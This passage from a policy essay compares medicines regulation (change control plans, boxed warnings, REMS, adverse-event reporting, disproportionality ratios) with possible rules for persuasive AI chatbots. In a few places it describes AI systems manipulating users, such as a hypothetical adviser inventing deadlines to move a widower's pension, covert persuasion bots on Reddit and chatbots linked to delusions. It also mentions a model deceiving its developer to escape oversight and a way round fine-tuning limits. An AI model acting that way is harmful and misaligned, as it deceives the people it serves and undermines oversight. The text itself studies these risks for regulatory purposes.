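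The FDA's partial answer is the predetermined change control plan. In its application, a company describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what effects it might have. If the agency agrees, the company can make those changes without a new application, as long as the product passes the tests and keeps its intended use. According to Covington, the agency accepted the first such plans as early as 2020, before Congress expressly authorised them.

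For the investment adviser, a plan might allow the firm to update fund information after an automated accuracy check. If the firm changed the underlying model, it would have to repeat phase 2 with several hundred savers. A plan should not cover giving the adviser a memory of personal conversations or letting it start conversations with savers. Those changes would alter the kind of influence it has, so the firm would have to apply again.

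These plans have limits. Many companies build on someone else's model, which the owner may alter without asking. The FDA has asked for ideas on how to handle this, such as contracts that require notice. Limbic tested its system with four different underlying models and got similar ratings from each, which suggests that strict checks around a model can partly offset the effects of changing it. A general assistant is not confined so narrowly, and its developer could hardly list in advance everything an update might do.

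Updates to conversational AI are also harder to test than updates to most medical software. A company can run the same X-rays through each new version of a scanner's software, but it can't replay an old conversation, because the person would have answered differently if the model had replied differently. Some updates will therefore need new volunteers. Chakraborty points out that the FDA's guidance does not specify how to measure safety over time, so each company has to propose its own measure.

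Small changes can also add up. If a plan lets each update raise the share of unsuitable investments by up to half a percentage point, ten updates could raise it by five points without breaking the rule. The regulator should therefore compare every version with the one it originally approved. Even then, the firm would often retire the model that the savers talked to before the twelve-month follow-up in phase 3 ended.

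## Warnings and restricted access after approval

Because trials miss rare harms, regulators often attach conditions when they approve a risky drug. The mildest is the label, which lists the approved use, the dose, the known side effects and who should not take the drug. If a danger is serious enough, the FDA makes the company put a boxed warning, printed inside a black border, at the top of the label. A prescription requirement is stricter, because a doctor has to agree before the patient can get the drug.

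For some drugs, the FDA requires a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy (REMS), a set of precautions that the manufacturer must organise. A REMS can limit supply to certified doctors and pharmacies, require patients to take the drug in front of staff, or record every patient and their test results in a registry. These measures are harder to ignore than a label, but they take time and money, and some patients go without the drug as a result.

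### The boxed warning on antidepressants

In October 2004 the FDA required a boxed warning on all antidepressants about suicidal thoughts and behaviour in children and adolescents. It extended the warning to young adults in 2007. The evidence came from 23 placebo-controlled trials, in which experts reclassified the reports of possible suicidal behaviour without knowing who had taken the drug and who the placebo. The odds of suicidal thoughts or behaviour were 1.7 times as high on an antidepressant as on a placebo (Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry, 2020, *Duty to Warn*). Nobody in the trials died by suicide, but this is weak evidence about ordinary patients, because most of the trials excluded people who were actively suicidal and staff saw the participants often.

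The FDA wanted doctors to monitor young patients on antidepressants more closely, but there is no sign that they did. *Intended and unintended outcomes after FDA pediatric antidepressant warnings* (Soumerai, Koppel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the 11 most soundly designed of 34 studies of what followed the warnings. Only one of the 11 had measured monitoring, and it found no increase. Howell reports in *The potential danger of unintended outcomes after FDA pediatric antidepressant warnings* that fewer than 5% of young patients were seen as often as the FDA advised, both before and after the warnings. Several of the reviewed studies found that young people received less mental health care after the warnings.

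The most disputed of these findings concerns suicide attempts and comes from Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2014), *Changes in antidepressant use by young people and suicidal behavior*. They used records from 11 American health plans from 2000 to 2010, covering about 2.5 million people aged 10 to 29 and 5 million older adults. They projected the trends from before the warnings and compared them with what happened. In the second year after the warnings, antidepressant use was 31% below the projection among adolescents and 24% below it among young adults. It was also 14.5% below the projection among adults over 30, whom the warnings did not mention.

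Over the same period, poisonings by psychotropic drugs, which the researchers used as a proxy for suicide attempts, rose 22% above the projection among adolescents and 34% among young adults. This was about 77 extra poisonings among 2.5 million young people, and suicides did not change.

Critics mostly object to using these poisonings as a proxy for suicide attempts. Lu and colleagues wrote that about 80% of such poisonings are suicide attempts, but Spielmans and colleagues point out that this figure comes from Canadian patients and that the same validation study found only 67% among Americans. The proxy also misses about 60% of attempts. Two researchers from the validation study co-wrote a reply to Lu and colleagues, citing five other data sources that showed no rise in attempts or suicides. The psychiatrist Mark Olfson suggested in Psychiatric News (2014) that the extra poisonings might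 reflect drug misuse, since accidental poisonings from stimulants had been rising. Moore (2014), in *Antidepressants increase, rather than decrease, risk of suicidal behaviours in younger patients*, objected that insurance claims are generally unsuitable for measuring suicide attempts.

Lu and colleagues' own checks partly support the critics. When they counted poisonings by any drug, the increase shrank to 14% among adolescents and disappeared among young adults. Spielmans and colleagues' objection that antidepressant use barely changed is weaker. They note that it changed by less than one percentage point, but only about 2% of adolescents would have been taking the drugs in any quarter, so a fall of 0.7 points means that nearly a third of the expected patients were not taking them.

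The evidence on deaths is also unsettled. Soumerai and colleagues concluded that suicides rose markedly after the warnings. In Psychiatric News' *Youth Suicides Increased After FDA Required Antidepressant Warnings* (2020), Soumerai, also the senior author of Lu's study, blamed "fear and stigma" among families and doctors. Spielmans and colleagues reply that prescriptions and youth suicides rose together in later years. Both sides compare national trends, but many other things affect suicide over a decade. Goodman and Storch (2020) side with Spielmans and colleagues but accept that most of the data are correlational. Goodman is hardly neutral, since he chaired the FDA committee whose hearings led to the warning. Studies that follow individual patients are better suited to the question, and Pies (2026), in *What Do Patient-Level Studies Tell Us About Antidepressants and Suicide Risk?*, reads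 them as showing no increase in completed suicide among the young.

The fall in treatment is much better established than the rise in suicidal behaviour, though the fall may not last everywhere. In the Netherlands and Britain, use of the main class of antidepressants dropped temporarily during periods of heavy news coverage but still doubled between 2000 and 2010, according to *A 10-Year Analysis of the Effects of Media Coverage of Regulatory Warnings*.

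Britain's medicines regulator evidently thinks better wording and timing can inform patients about antidepressants without frightening them off. In October 2026 the MHRA (2026) announced a boxed warning for antidepressant leaflets, a card in or on the medicine box explaining where to get help, and a separate leaflet for patients first discussing the drugs with a clinician. It said the aim was "not to discourage use". It would be worth measuring whether prescriptions fall anyway.

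### Telling people that an AI is persuading them

Most companion chatbot laws rely on a label that identifies the chatbot as an AI. Experiments on such labels have had very different results.

In *Machines vs. Humans*, Xueming Luo, Siliang Tong and colleagues (2019) studied sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial company. A chatbot that didn't disclose that it was a machine sold as well as skilled human staff. When it disclosed this at the start of the call, purchases fell by about 80%. Customers became curt and thought the bot less knowledgeable, although it was following the same script.

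*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Isabel Gallegos, Chen Shani and colleagues, 2025) found no such drop. About 1,600 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy. Some were told that an AI expert had written it, some were told that a human expert had, and some saw no label. The messages moved opinion by nearly ten points on average. The labels did not significantly change this effect, even though most people believed them.

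Attitudes to AI changed a lot between the two experiments, which may explain some of the gap. The settings also differed. Luo's customers had not asked for the call and could hang up, whereas Gallegos's participants had been paid to read to the end. A label may therefore help people avoid persuasive AI without making them less likely to be persuaded if they engage with it.

People who stay also remain persuadable when they know the chatbot's purpose, as the book-buying and election experiments showed.

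A more specific warning might work better. For example, when a chatbot recommends a fund, it could show "this fund pays us a commission" next to a button that switches to a neutral adviser. Nobody seems to have tested this on a large scale. A trial should also count the people who stop using the chatbot, because the antidepressant warning shows that a warning can deter people from treatment that would have helped them. A bold warning on a therapy bot may do more harm than good if it drives away people who have no other treatment.

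### Esketamine under observation

Esketamine is a nasal spray for depression that other drugs have not relieved. It can make people drowsy, raise their blood pressure and cause dissociation, a feeling of detachment from oneself or one's surroundings. The FDA approved it in 2019 but allowed only certified clinics and pharmacies to supply it. Patients must take the spray at the clinic, stay under observation for at least two hours, and not drive until the next day. Clinics can't send the drug home with patients, which also makes it harder to misuse or resell. Clinics must enrol outpatients in a registry.

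These rules suit the drug because its most obvious dangers appear within two hours and then pass. It is hard to say how much harm the rules have prevented, because every American patient has been subject to them, leaving no unsupervised group for comparison.

Patients can also avoid the programme by taking ketamine, an old anaesthetic. Esketamine is one of ketamine's two mirror-image forms, but doctors may legally prescribe ketamine for depression without any of these precautions. Online clinics have posted it to people's homes, and in October 2023 the FDA warned about the dangers of taking it there unsupervised. Tight restrictions on one product are less effective if an unrestricted product does much the same thing.

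### The end of the clozapine registry

Clozapine treats schizophrenia when other drugs have failed. In rare cases it destroys so many white blood cells that an infection can kill the patient. American doctors, pharmacies and patients therefore had to enrol in a programme, and a pharmacist could not hand over the drug until the doctor had reported the patient's blood count.

In February 2025, the FDA stopped expecting anyone to take part in the programme, which it abolished on 13 June (FDA, 2025). It had examined 20 years of data on the drug's risk, doctors' understanding of that risk, and how often they tested patients' blood. The risk was greatest in the first 18 weeks and never reached zero. But doctors understood it much better than when the FDA approved the drug in 1989, and clinics had made the blood tests routine.

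Patients and carers also told the agency's advisers in November 2024 that the programme sometimes blocked access to clozapine and caused dangerous interruptions to treatment. The advisers voted 14 to 1 against its main requirements, according to Psychiatric News' *FDA Announces Elimination of Clozapine REMS* (2025). For someone with severe schizophrenia, a missing form could lead to a relapse. The boxed warning remains, and the FDA still recommends the blood tests, but pharmacists can now dispense clozapine even if a result is late.

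The registry may have helped to create the habits that later made it unnecessary, so its abolition doesn't prove that introducing it in 1989 was a mistake. But the FDA took more than 35 years to conclude that the registry was no longer needed, which suggests that a restriction should come with a date for review.

### Oregon's psilocybin centres

Oregon restricts access to psilocybin, the active ingredient of magic mushrooms, without involving doctors. The drug is illegal under federal law, but since 2023 adults in Oregon have been able to take it without a diagnosis or prescription at a licensed service centre with a licensed facilitator. They attend a preparation session first and stay at the centre until the effects wear off.

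Oregon's psilocybin centres must tell the state about clients' bad reactions. According to the regulator, Oregon Psilocybin Services, the centres served 1,509 clients between January and April 2025 and reported two severe behavioural reactions, three medical reactions and one reaction after a session. That is about four per 1,000 clients, although with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 9. The centres also have a reason not to look too hard for problems that might threaten their licences.

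Researchers at Oregon Health & Science University followed some clients for longer. Four had serious reactions, all during their first experience of psilocybin, and one went to hospital after becoming violent. According to OPB's *Real-world study of Oregon's nonmedical psilocybin program shows promise* (2026), three participants reported new thoughts of death or suicide a week after the session, and six did by three months. Some people seek out psilocybin because they are already depressed, so the drug may not have caused these thoughts. But staff who supervise a client for only an afternoon would miss problems that appear months later.

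The study's leader, Todd Korthuis, told OPB that many people had expected more harm than in clinical trials because the centres control conditions less tightly, but that this had not happened. He also said that the centres' clients were somewhat healthier than trial patients, so the comparison favours the centres. The clients were also richer than most Oregonians, and about a third had household incomes above $200,000. The sample covers only a small fraction of the more than 20,000 people who have used the service, but sessions often cost over $1,000, which probably keeps many others out.

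Licensing the premises lets officials inspect them and punish the licence holder. In 2025 Oregon Psilocybin Services, the state regulator, received 51 complaints, carried out 60 investigations, imposed 18 civil penalties and revoked four licences, according to its *2025 Year End Data Summary*.

The FDA has not yet decided whether to approve psilocybin as a medicine. On 9 November 2026, Compass Pathways completed its application for approval to treat depression that has resisted other drugs, and it hopes to start selling in the first half of 2027 (Kuntz, 2026, *NDA Submission Complete*). On 12 November, Reuters reported that the agency had shelved the fast-track scheme that might have produced a decision within two months, though the health department says the scheme continues. A standard review takes 10 to 12 months, and a second applicant, the non-profit Usona Institute, has reportedly filed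 too (Psychiatric Times, 2026, *What the FDA's Reported Voucher Pause Could Mean for Psilocybin Reviews*). Even after approval, federal drug enforcement officials and the states would have to reclassify the drug before anyone could sell it. Trained therapists supported the patients in Compass's trials, so the FDA would also have to decide whether to require a similar setting for other patients.

### What these conditions would look like for AI

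**Age checks** are the simplest to copy, because Oregon's centres and pharmacies already check identity documents. A website can also ask for a document, or it can estimate age from a user's face or writing. Estimates produce many errors when an app has millions of users. If a companion app has nine million adult users and one million children, and its software misjudges 5% of each group, it would let in 50,000 children and require 450,000 adults to prove their age with a document. Many of those adults would rather not give one to a company that stores their most private conversations. These errors may be acceptable for a companion chatbot, but they are harder to justify for an assistant that people mostly ask about recipes.

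**Session limits** resemble a maximum dose. In 2025 Character.AI capped teenagers' open-ended chats at two hours a day before ending them altogether. There is little evidence that governments can make such limits work. In 2019 China restricted children to 90 minutes of online games on most days. David Zendle, Catherine Flick and colleagues (2023) analysed more than seven billion hours of play and found no credible sign that heavy gaming had fallen. Their data didn't identify players' ages, so they could have missed a drop among children, but children could also have evaded the limit by borrowing an adult's account or switching games.

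A two-hour limit would not prevent political persuasion, because the chatbots in AISI's largest study changed opinions in nine minutes. For companion chatbots, a hard cut-off can interrupt help that a user needs, as restrictions on clozapine can. The app might close while a user is describing a plan to kill himself, when he has no other help. In a crisis, the app should suspend the limit and connect the user to a person.

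**Identity checks** should apply to the campaigns and companies that use AI to persuade, not to the people they persuade, because a registry of those people would amount to a state file of citizens' political conversations. A campaign would have to prove its identity before a developer or messaging service gave it access. Investigators would then know whom to ask about the campaign's messages, though the messages would be no less persuasive.

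**Supervised access** would follow the esketamine model. A therapy bot that encourages trauma patients to relive a memory could run only inside a certified clinic's system, with a clinician on call. This makes sense where the danger is severe and appears during the session. It would work poorly against dependence that develops slowly, which supervisors would miss much as Oregon's facilitators would miss suicidal thoughts months later. It would also repeat the clozapine problem if there were too few clinics.

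**Limits on fine-tuning**, which is further training of a finished model on chosen examples, would be meant to stop customers from making a model more persuasive. A developer that trains customised versions on its own computers can inspect the examples and refuse a set of successful sales pitches. But a campaign could use a second model to pick the first model's most persuasive drafts, as AISI did. If the second model ran on the campaign's own machine, the developer of the first would see only a customer asking for many drafts. This workaround would matter little for now, because AISI's methods barely made the commercial models more persuasive.

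### Enforcing rules on models that anyone can copy

A government that restricts a drug can inspect factories, license pharmacies and search parcels at the border. If the drug turns out to be dangerous, the maker can recall it, and the supply eventually runs out. The developer of an open-weight model can't recall the files after releasing them, and the supply doesn't run out because people can keep copying them.

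The unrestricted models are also nearly as good as the restricted ones. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated from benchmark scores that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American one was about six months behind. These scores measure general ability. The gap in persuasiveness could be larger, but it may well be smaller, because anyone can train an open-weight model to persuade, as AISI did with Llama. A determined campaign can therefore get around a rule that binds only closed models by waiting a few months for open-weight models to catch up or by training one to persuade.

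Restricting access is also harder when the developer is foreign, as Italy found with the Chinese company DeepSeek. In January 2025 the Italian data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, and its app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. That stopped most casual users from installing it. But Italians could still download DeepSeek's model and run it at home, because the order covered only the company's handling of their data.

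Restrictions can still reach most users, because few people download model files. Most use AI through a handful of popular apps, and a regulator can fine the companies behind them or have the apps removed from stores. Someone who runs a companion model on their own computer avoids the age check and the session limit, but doing so takes some trouble and mainly affects that person.

A campaign that builds its own persuasive AI still has to reach voters, usually through a social network, an advertising company or a telephone carrier. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. The Federal Communications Commission fined the political consultant responsible, Steve Kramer, $6 million. Lingo Telecom, which had carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million and to check its customers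 more carefully. Investigators could trace the calls, so they did not need control over the model that made the voice.

Tracing works less well when the messages look like ordinary conversation. Reddit moderators learned of the University of Zurich's bots only when the researchers told them. A platform could look for accounts that write faster than a person could or invent conflicting personal histories, but a careful operator would slow the bots down and keep their stories consistent. The platform also earns money from activity on its site, so a regulator would have to penalise it for failing to look for bots.

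Private fraud is even harder to control. A criminal who runs an open-weight model at home and courts a widower through encrypted messages doesn't buy advertisements or register with anyone, and the messaging company can't read what he writes. But he eventually needs the victim to send money, so a bank that delays an unusual transfer and calls the customer may prevent more harm than any restriction on the model.

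## Finding and reporting harm after release

Somebody has to notice a harm before a regulator can warn people about it or restrict a product because of it. Medicines regulators rely heavily on spontaneous reporting, which is cheap and covers everyone who takes a drug. But it works only if people recognise that something has gone wrong and connect it with the product. People persuaded by a chatbot may not realise that anything is wrong or connect it with the chatbot.

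### From one patient to a new warning

Suppose a woman in Lyon starts taking a new drug for restless legs and two months later begins gambling away her wages. The leaflet doesn't mention gambling, but she suspects the drug and reports it on the French medicines regulator's website. She could also have told her doctor or the manufacturer, which would have had 15 days to pass on a serious case.

Staff code her description with a standard medical term, so software can group her report with those from people who described the same problem in other words. The report then enters EudraVigilance, a database that the European Medicines Agency (EMA) runs for the EU. Software regularly screens the database for events that appear with a drug more often than expected. Such a pattern may be a safety signal, which is a sign of a possible new harm that calls for investigation.

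If gambling stands out, EMA staff check whether the evidence justifies a closer look. The member of the agency's safety committee responsible for the drug must then confirm the signal, and the whole committee assesses whether the drug is the likely cause. According to EMA's *Signal management* page, the committee can decide that no action is needed, ask for more data or a new study, change the leaflet or call for urgent restrictions. Adding gambling to the leaflet may help future patients' families recognise the problem before the savings are gone.

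Few potential signals of harm reach a formal safety assessment. EudraVigilance received about 1.77 million reports in 2025, concerning some 1.13 million cases, according to EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026). Agency staff reviewed 1,201 potential signals for medicines with EU-wide authorisation. The safety committee assessed 60 confirmed signals, including some for medicines that only individual countries had authorised. By the end of the year, 26 of the 60 had led to changes in the information for patients and doctors, and the committee was still assessing 21. One signal concerned a new aspect of clozapine's danger to white blood cells, decades after the drug first went on sale.

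From 2018 to 2025, the EU also made some companies search the database for signals about their own drugs. They submitted 61 signals, of which regulators considered 13 valid and confirmed only one. The companies may have had little to add, because regulators were already screening the same reports. Even so, it would be unwise to leave the search for harm from persuasive AI entirely to the firms that sell it.

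### How a ratio raises the alarm

A regulator with a million reports needs a way to decide which to read first. The first version of EudraVigilance's analysis software used the proportional reporting ratio (PRR), which divides the share of a product's reports that concern a particular event by the same share for all other products. The table applies the PRR to an invented database of reports about chatbots.

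| | Delusions | Any other problem | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot X | a = 30 | b = 970 | 1,000 |
| All other chatbots | c = 60 | d = 9,940 | 10,000 |

Here *a* is the number of reports about chatbot X that mention delusions, and *b* is the number about chatbot X that mention only other problems. For all the other chatbots together, *c* is the number of reports that mention delusions and *d* the number that don't. The formula is:

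PRR = [a/(a+b)] / [c/(c+d)] = (30/1,000) / (60/10,000) = 0.03/0.006 = 5

Delusions therefore make up five times as large a share of the reports about chatbot X as of the other reports. *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation* (Evans, Waller and Davis, 2001) gives the usual thresholds: at least three cases, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts depart from those expected if the product and the event were unrelated. Chatbot X easily meets all three thresholds, with a chi-squared value of about 65.

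Evans and his co-authors tried the method on 15 drugs that were new to the British market and had attracted many reports, and it produced 481 signals. On closer inspection, 70% were side effects doctors already knew about, 13% probably came from the patient's illness, and 17% needed further investigation. The ratio is useful for sorting reports, though most of the signals it produces don't point to new side effects.

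Publicity alone could give chatbot X its ratio of 5. Suppose 100 of its users have had delusions but only six have reported them, and the database holds 970 reports of its other problems. Delusions then make up six of its 976 reports, almost the same share as for the other chatbots, so the ratio is about 1. A newspaper then runs a story about chatbot X and delusions, and 24 more of the 100 users send in reports. Delusions now make up 30 of 1,000 reports and the ratio is 5, although nobody else has become deluded. Because a high ratio may reflect only people's reporting habits, EMA's *Guideline on the use of statistical signal detection methods* (2006), a consultation draft, calls it a "signal of disproportionate reporting". A clinician therefore has to examine the cases.

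The method can also miss a real harm. If 5,000 users complain that they dislike chatbot X's new voice, delusions make up only 30 of its 6,000 reports and the ratio drops to 0.83. And if every chatbot causes delusions equally often, each will have a ratio of about 1, because the method compares products only with one another. This is a bigger problem for AI than for medicines, because a drug database contains thousands of substances that work in different ways, whereas the popular chatbots resemble each other and may well share their faults.

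### Missing reports and missing users

In the chatbot example, only six of the 100 affected users sent in a report before the newspaper story, which is about normal for medicines. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, reviewed 37 studies that had searched intensively for drug reactions and compared the results with official reports. In the median study, 94% of the reactions never reached the reporting system. In studies of specific serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was still 85%.

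Doctors fail to report even reactions that they can't overlook. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin peels away. The national reporting programme had received reports of only 4% of the 674 cases.

Patients can report directly, but they sent in only about 6% of the reports that EudraVigilance received in 2025. *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients* (Costa, Abeijon and colleagues, 2023) reviews 13 studies of why patients don't report. The most common reason was ignorance, which included not recognising a reaction and not knowing that patients could report one. Others thought reporting was too much trouble, or assumed that any drug on the market must be safe. Better-educated people were more likely to report, so a database can underrepresent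 less-educated people, who may be the least able to protect themselves.

Reports also lack a denominator, the number of people who used the product. Thirty reports of delusions would be alarming if chatbot X had 10,000 users, but much less so if it had 100 million. Drug regulators have to estimate use from sales or prescriptions, whereas an AI company knows how many accounts were active each week and for how long. A regulator could fix this weakness by requiring the company to include those figures with its reports.

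### The varenicline alarm

Varenicline, sold as Chantix in the United States, helps people stop smoking. The trials before its approval left out people with mental illness, although they are more likely than others to smoke. According to Pharmacy Times' *FDA Panel Recommends Removing Boxed Warning from Chantix Label*, thousands of reports of serious adverse effects followed, including hostility, depression and suicidal behaviour. In 2009 the FDA required a boxed warning about psychiatric effects and ordered the manufacturers of varenicline and a similar drug, bupropion, to run a large trial.

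The reports were hard to interpret because giving up smoking can itself make people agitated or depressed. The trial dealt with this by randomly assigning 8,058 smokers to varenicline, bupropion, nicotine patches or a placebo. Among smokers with no psychiatric diagnosis, 3.1% of those on varenicline had a significant psychiatric problem, compared with 4.1% on the placebo. Among those with a diagnosis, the figures were 12.2% and 9.5%, a difference just short of statistical significance. The FDA (2016) concluded that the risk was lower than it had suspected, though still present, and removed the boxed warning.

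The warning had been in place for seven years. Varenicline roughly doubled the proportion of smokers who stayed off cigarettes until the end of the trial, so smokers who avoided the drug out of fear may have lost a good chance to quit. But the FDA could not have known this in 2009, and it was right to order a trial along with the warning.

Reports about companion chatbots have the same weakness as those about varenicline. Lonely and distressed people are probably more likely than others to use a companion chatbot, so many users would have had a crisis anyway. A regulator that received a thousand such reports would need the power to order a randomised comparison, for instance between the chatbot's current version and one that encourages users to log off. Without that power, it would have to choose between ignoring the reports and acting on what might be a false alarm.

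### Why studies of behaviour miss harm

Harm from psychological treatments is harder to find than harm from drugs, partly because researchers have seldom looked for it. In 2012 a committee monitoring a British trial noticed more overdoses, self-harm and suicide attempts among people with personality disorder who were receiving education and problem-solving sessions than among those who weren't. The trial stopped recruiting. *The recording of adverse events from psychological treatments in clinical trials* (Duggan, Parry and colleagues, 2014) then examined 82 trials funded by Britain's National Institute for Health Research. It found no earlier trial that had stopped for such a reason, and none of the 14 completed trials of psychological treatments mentioned an adverse event in its final report.

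Something probably did go wrong in those 14 trials. In one back-pain trial, about a fifth of patients who took a placebo reported an adverse event (Abdel Shaheed, Maher and colleagues, 2022, *Strengthening the reporting of harms of all interventions in clinical trials*). People fall ill and have bad weeks whatever treatment they get, so if a trial records no adverse events, the researchers probably didn't ask about them.

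When researchers did plan to record harm, they often borrowed a checklist from drug trials. Among the protocols for psychological treatments that listed adverse events, 39% included birth defects, which therapy is unlikely to cause. Only a few mentioned self-harm or distress, even though therapy can easily make a patient more distressed.

Digital treatments have the same problem. *How have contemporary studies evaluating self-help digital mental health interventions* (Munir, Dallison and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies of self-help programmes for young people. Only 12 described how they assessed adverse events, and only eight reported them as an outcome. The review covered a limited set of studies, so these shares may not hold for digital treatments in general. In one of the eight, the app asked users to name three people who supported them, and some felt worse because they couldn't.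 Hospitals would not have recorded this kind of harm, and the other studies could have missed it.

Asking people whether they are satisfied with a treatment can miss harm. Duggan and colleagues describe the Cambridge-Somerville study, in which delinquent American boys received either five years of supportive counselling or the usual services. Thirty years after the study ended, researchers found that the counselling had made no difference in most matched pairs. In the pairs whose outcomes differed, the counselled boy had generally done worse, with more crime, alcoholism, mental illness and early death. The boys who had received the most help fared worst. Yet the boys and their parents had been grateful to the counsellors, so a regulator relying on complaints would have found nothing wrong.

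### Anticipating the harm of a persuasive chatbot

In *Recommendations on recording harms in randomised controlled trials of behaviour change interventions*, Papaioannou, Hamer-Kiwacz and colleagues (2024) define harm in a way that doesn't depend on illness. A harm is an event or unintended consequence that the intervention or a research procedure plausibly caused, and that is "of concern to a study participant or other relevant person". Their definition would cover a case they cite from Welsh schools, where some pupils chosen for a social skills group concluded that the teachers hated them.

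Researchers should then try to anticipate harms in three steps, which Papaioannou and colleagues take from earlier work on public health programmes. The steps are to theorise about how the intervention could backfire, search the literature for harms from similar interventions, and then ask the people affected which harms matter. In the paper's invented example, researchers running a trial ask older heavy drinkers to give up alcohol for a month. Some might drink more afterwards, take up another bad habit or feel ashamed of failing.

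The same steps would work for the investment firm's AI adviser in the earlier trial example. Its designers might begin with four theories:

- A saver who trusts the adviser may invest money that she needs for emergencies.
- She may stop discussing large decisions with her husband or an independent adviser.
- After a loss, she may give up investing altogether and leave her pension in cash.
- She may feel foolish about having believed a machine and hide the loss.

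The literature search should cover the mis-selling of pensions, high-pressure telephone sales and online gambling as well as chatbots. It would also find Google DeepMind's result that its model influenced people most in finance. In the third step, the designers would show the list to savers, their partners and debt counsellors. The counsellors might say that losing an emergency fund does far more damage than a poor return, because savers then have to use a credit card for repairs such as a broken boiler. The designers would then make the loss of an emergency fund the most urgent harm for the trial to record.

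Researchers would then ask every saver whether they had put off a bill or borrowed money since meeting the adviser, and how much it worried them. Papaioannou and colleagues also recommend an open question, because no list of harms will be complete. The researchers would ask the comparison group the same questions, because people put off bills for many reasons. With consent, they could also question savers' partners, who may notice a change in the household's finances before the saver does.

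The definition has an important gap for manipulation because it requires somebody to be concerned. A saver who believes the adviser's invented deadline won't be concerned. Her husband may be, if he finds out, but there may be nobody who worries about a voter who changes sides because of a false claim. In Akbulut and colleagues' terms, the definition covers outcome harm that someone notices but not process harm that goes unnoticed. A trial of persuasive AI should therefore also count manipulative messages, whether or not anyone objected to them.

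### What AI companies must report

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. Starting in July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred users to a crisis service and how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts. The reports must not identify users, and the office will publish the data.

The number of referrals is a poor measure of harm. A company that recognises nine out of ten users in crisis will report far more referrals than an equally popular rival that recognises one in ten, so the safer product may look more dangerous. The law also doesn't require companies to report how many users they have, which repeats the denominator problem. Nor does it require them to report whether the chatbot made anyone's crisis worse.

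The EU's AI Act comes closer to medical reporting. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days and within 10 days for a death. A serious incident is one in which the system directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
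- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The EU AI Act's reporting duty covers harm that a system causes indirectly, which matters because a chatbot can hurt people only through what they go on to do. But the duty applies only to high-risk systems, and the Act's list of these leaves out most companion chatbots and AI investment advisers. The list does include systems intended to influence how people vote, so the provider of a canvassing bot would have to report serious incidents. Because a changed vote is not an injury, the provider would have to report one only if the bot had also breached someone's fundamental rights. In 2026 the EU agreed to postpone the main high-risk rules, until December 2027 for systems on the list.

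Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Those who signed the EU's code of practice have accepted deadlines similar to those in Article 73, and the code counts serious harm to mental health as a serious incident. If a user of ChatGPT died and OpenAI had good reason to think that the model contributed, OpenAI would probably have to report it. This is the most useful of the current duties for the worst cases, but the developer must first learn of the death and then accept that its model may have played a part.

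American laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, focus instead on catastrophic harm. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include injuries from the theft of a model or from loss of control over it, and catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The law covers deception only where a model deceives its own developer to escape oversight, so deceiving users wouldn't qualify. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a deadline of 72 hours.

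Suppose an AI adviser invents a deadline to talk a widower into moving his pension into an unsuitable fund. The case wouldn't count under SB 243, because he is not in a suicidal crisis. Article 73 wouldn't apply, because the adviser is not a high-risk system. The developer could argue that the duty on general-purpose models doesn't apply either, because a bad investment is not serious harm to property, and would probably never hear of the case anyway. The frontier laws would apply only if his loss were part of a catastrophe. If he killed himself over the money, the European duty on developers might apply, but a report could then help only other people.

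A reporting rule for persuasion would need an earlier trigger. It could require a company to report when it finds that a product has repeatedly used false claims, invented urgency or threats to influence users' decisions, even if no one has lost money. Drug companies already have to report suspected reactions before anyone has proved the drug caused them.

### Searching the conversations

Active surveillance means searching for harm instead of waiting for reports. Drug regulators search insurance claims and hospital records, but chatbot companies have much richer material in their stored conversations.

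In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates from such a search. It estimated that in a given week about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares correspond to roughly 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the other two.

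Spontaneous reporting finds almost none of this. That same month, Wired reported that the Federal Trade Commission had received about 200 complaints mentioning ChatGPT since its launch, and only a handful alleged delusions or similar crises. The complainants blamed the chatbot, whereas OpenAI counted symptoms whatever their cause, but the gap is far too large for that difference to explain all of it.

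OpenAI's figures are also uncertain, as the company acknowledged, because the conversations are so rare that small changes in method can change the figures substantially. The clinicians who graded the chatbot's replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

Anthropic went further in January 2026 by looking for signs of influence as well as distress. Its researchers had a model examine about 1.5 million conversations with Claude for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. The model found a severe potential to distort beliefs about reality in roughly one conversation in 1,300, and to distort actions in about one in 6,000. These are judgements about what could happen, since the researchers usually couldn't see what users did next. The measure would still suit a regulator of persuasion better than a count of people in crisis.

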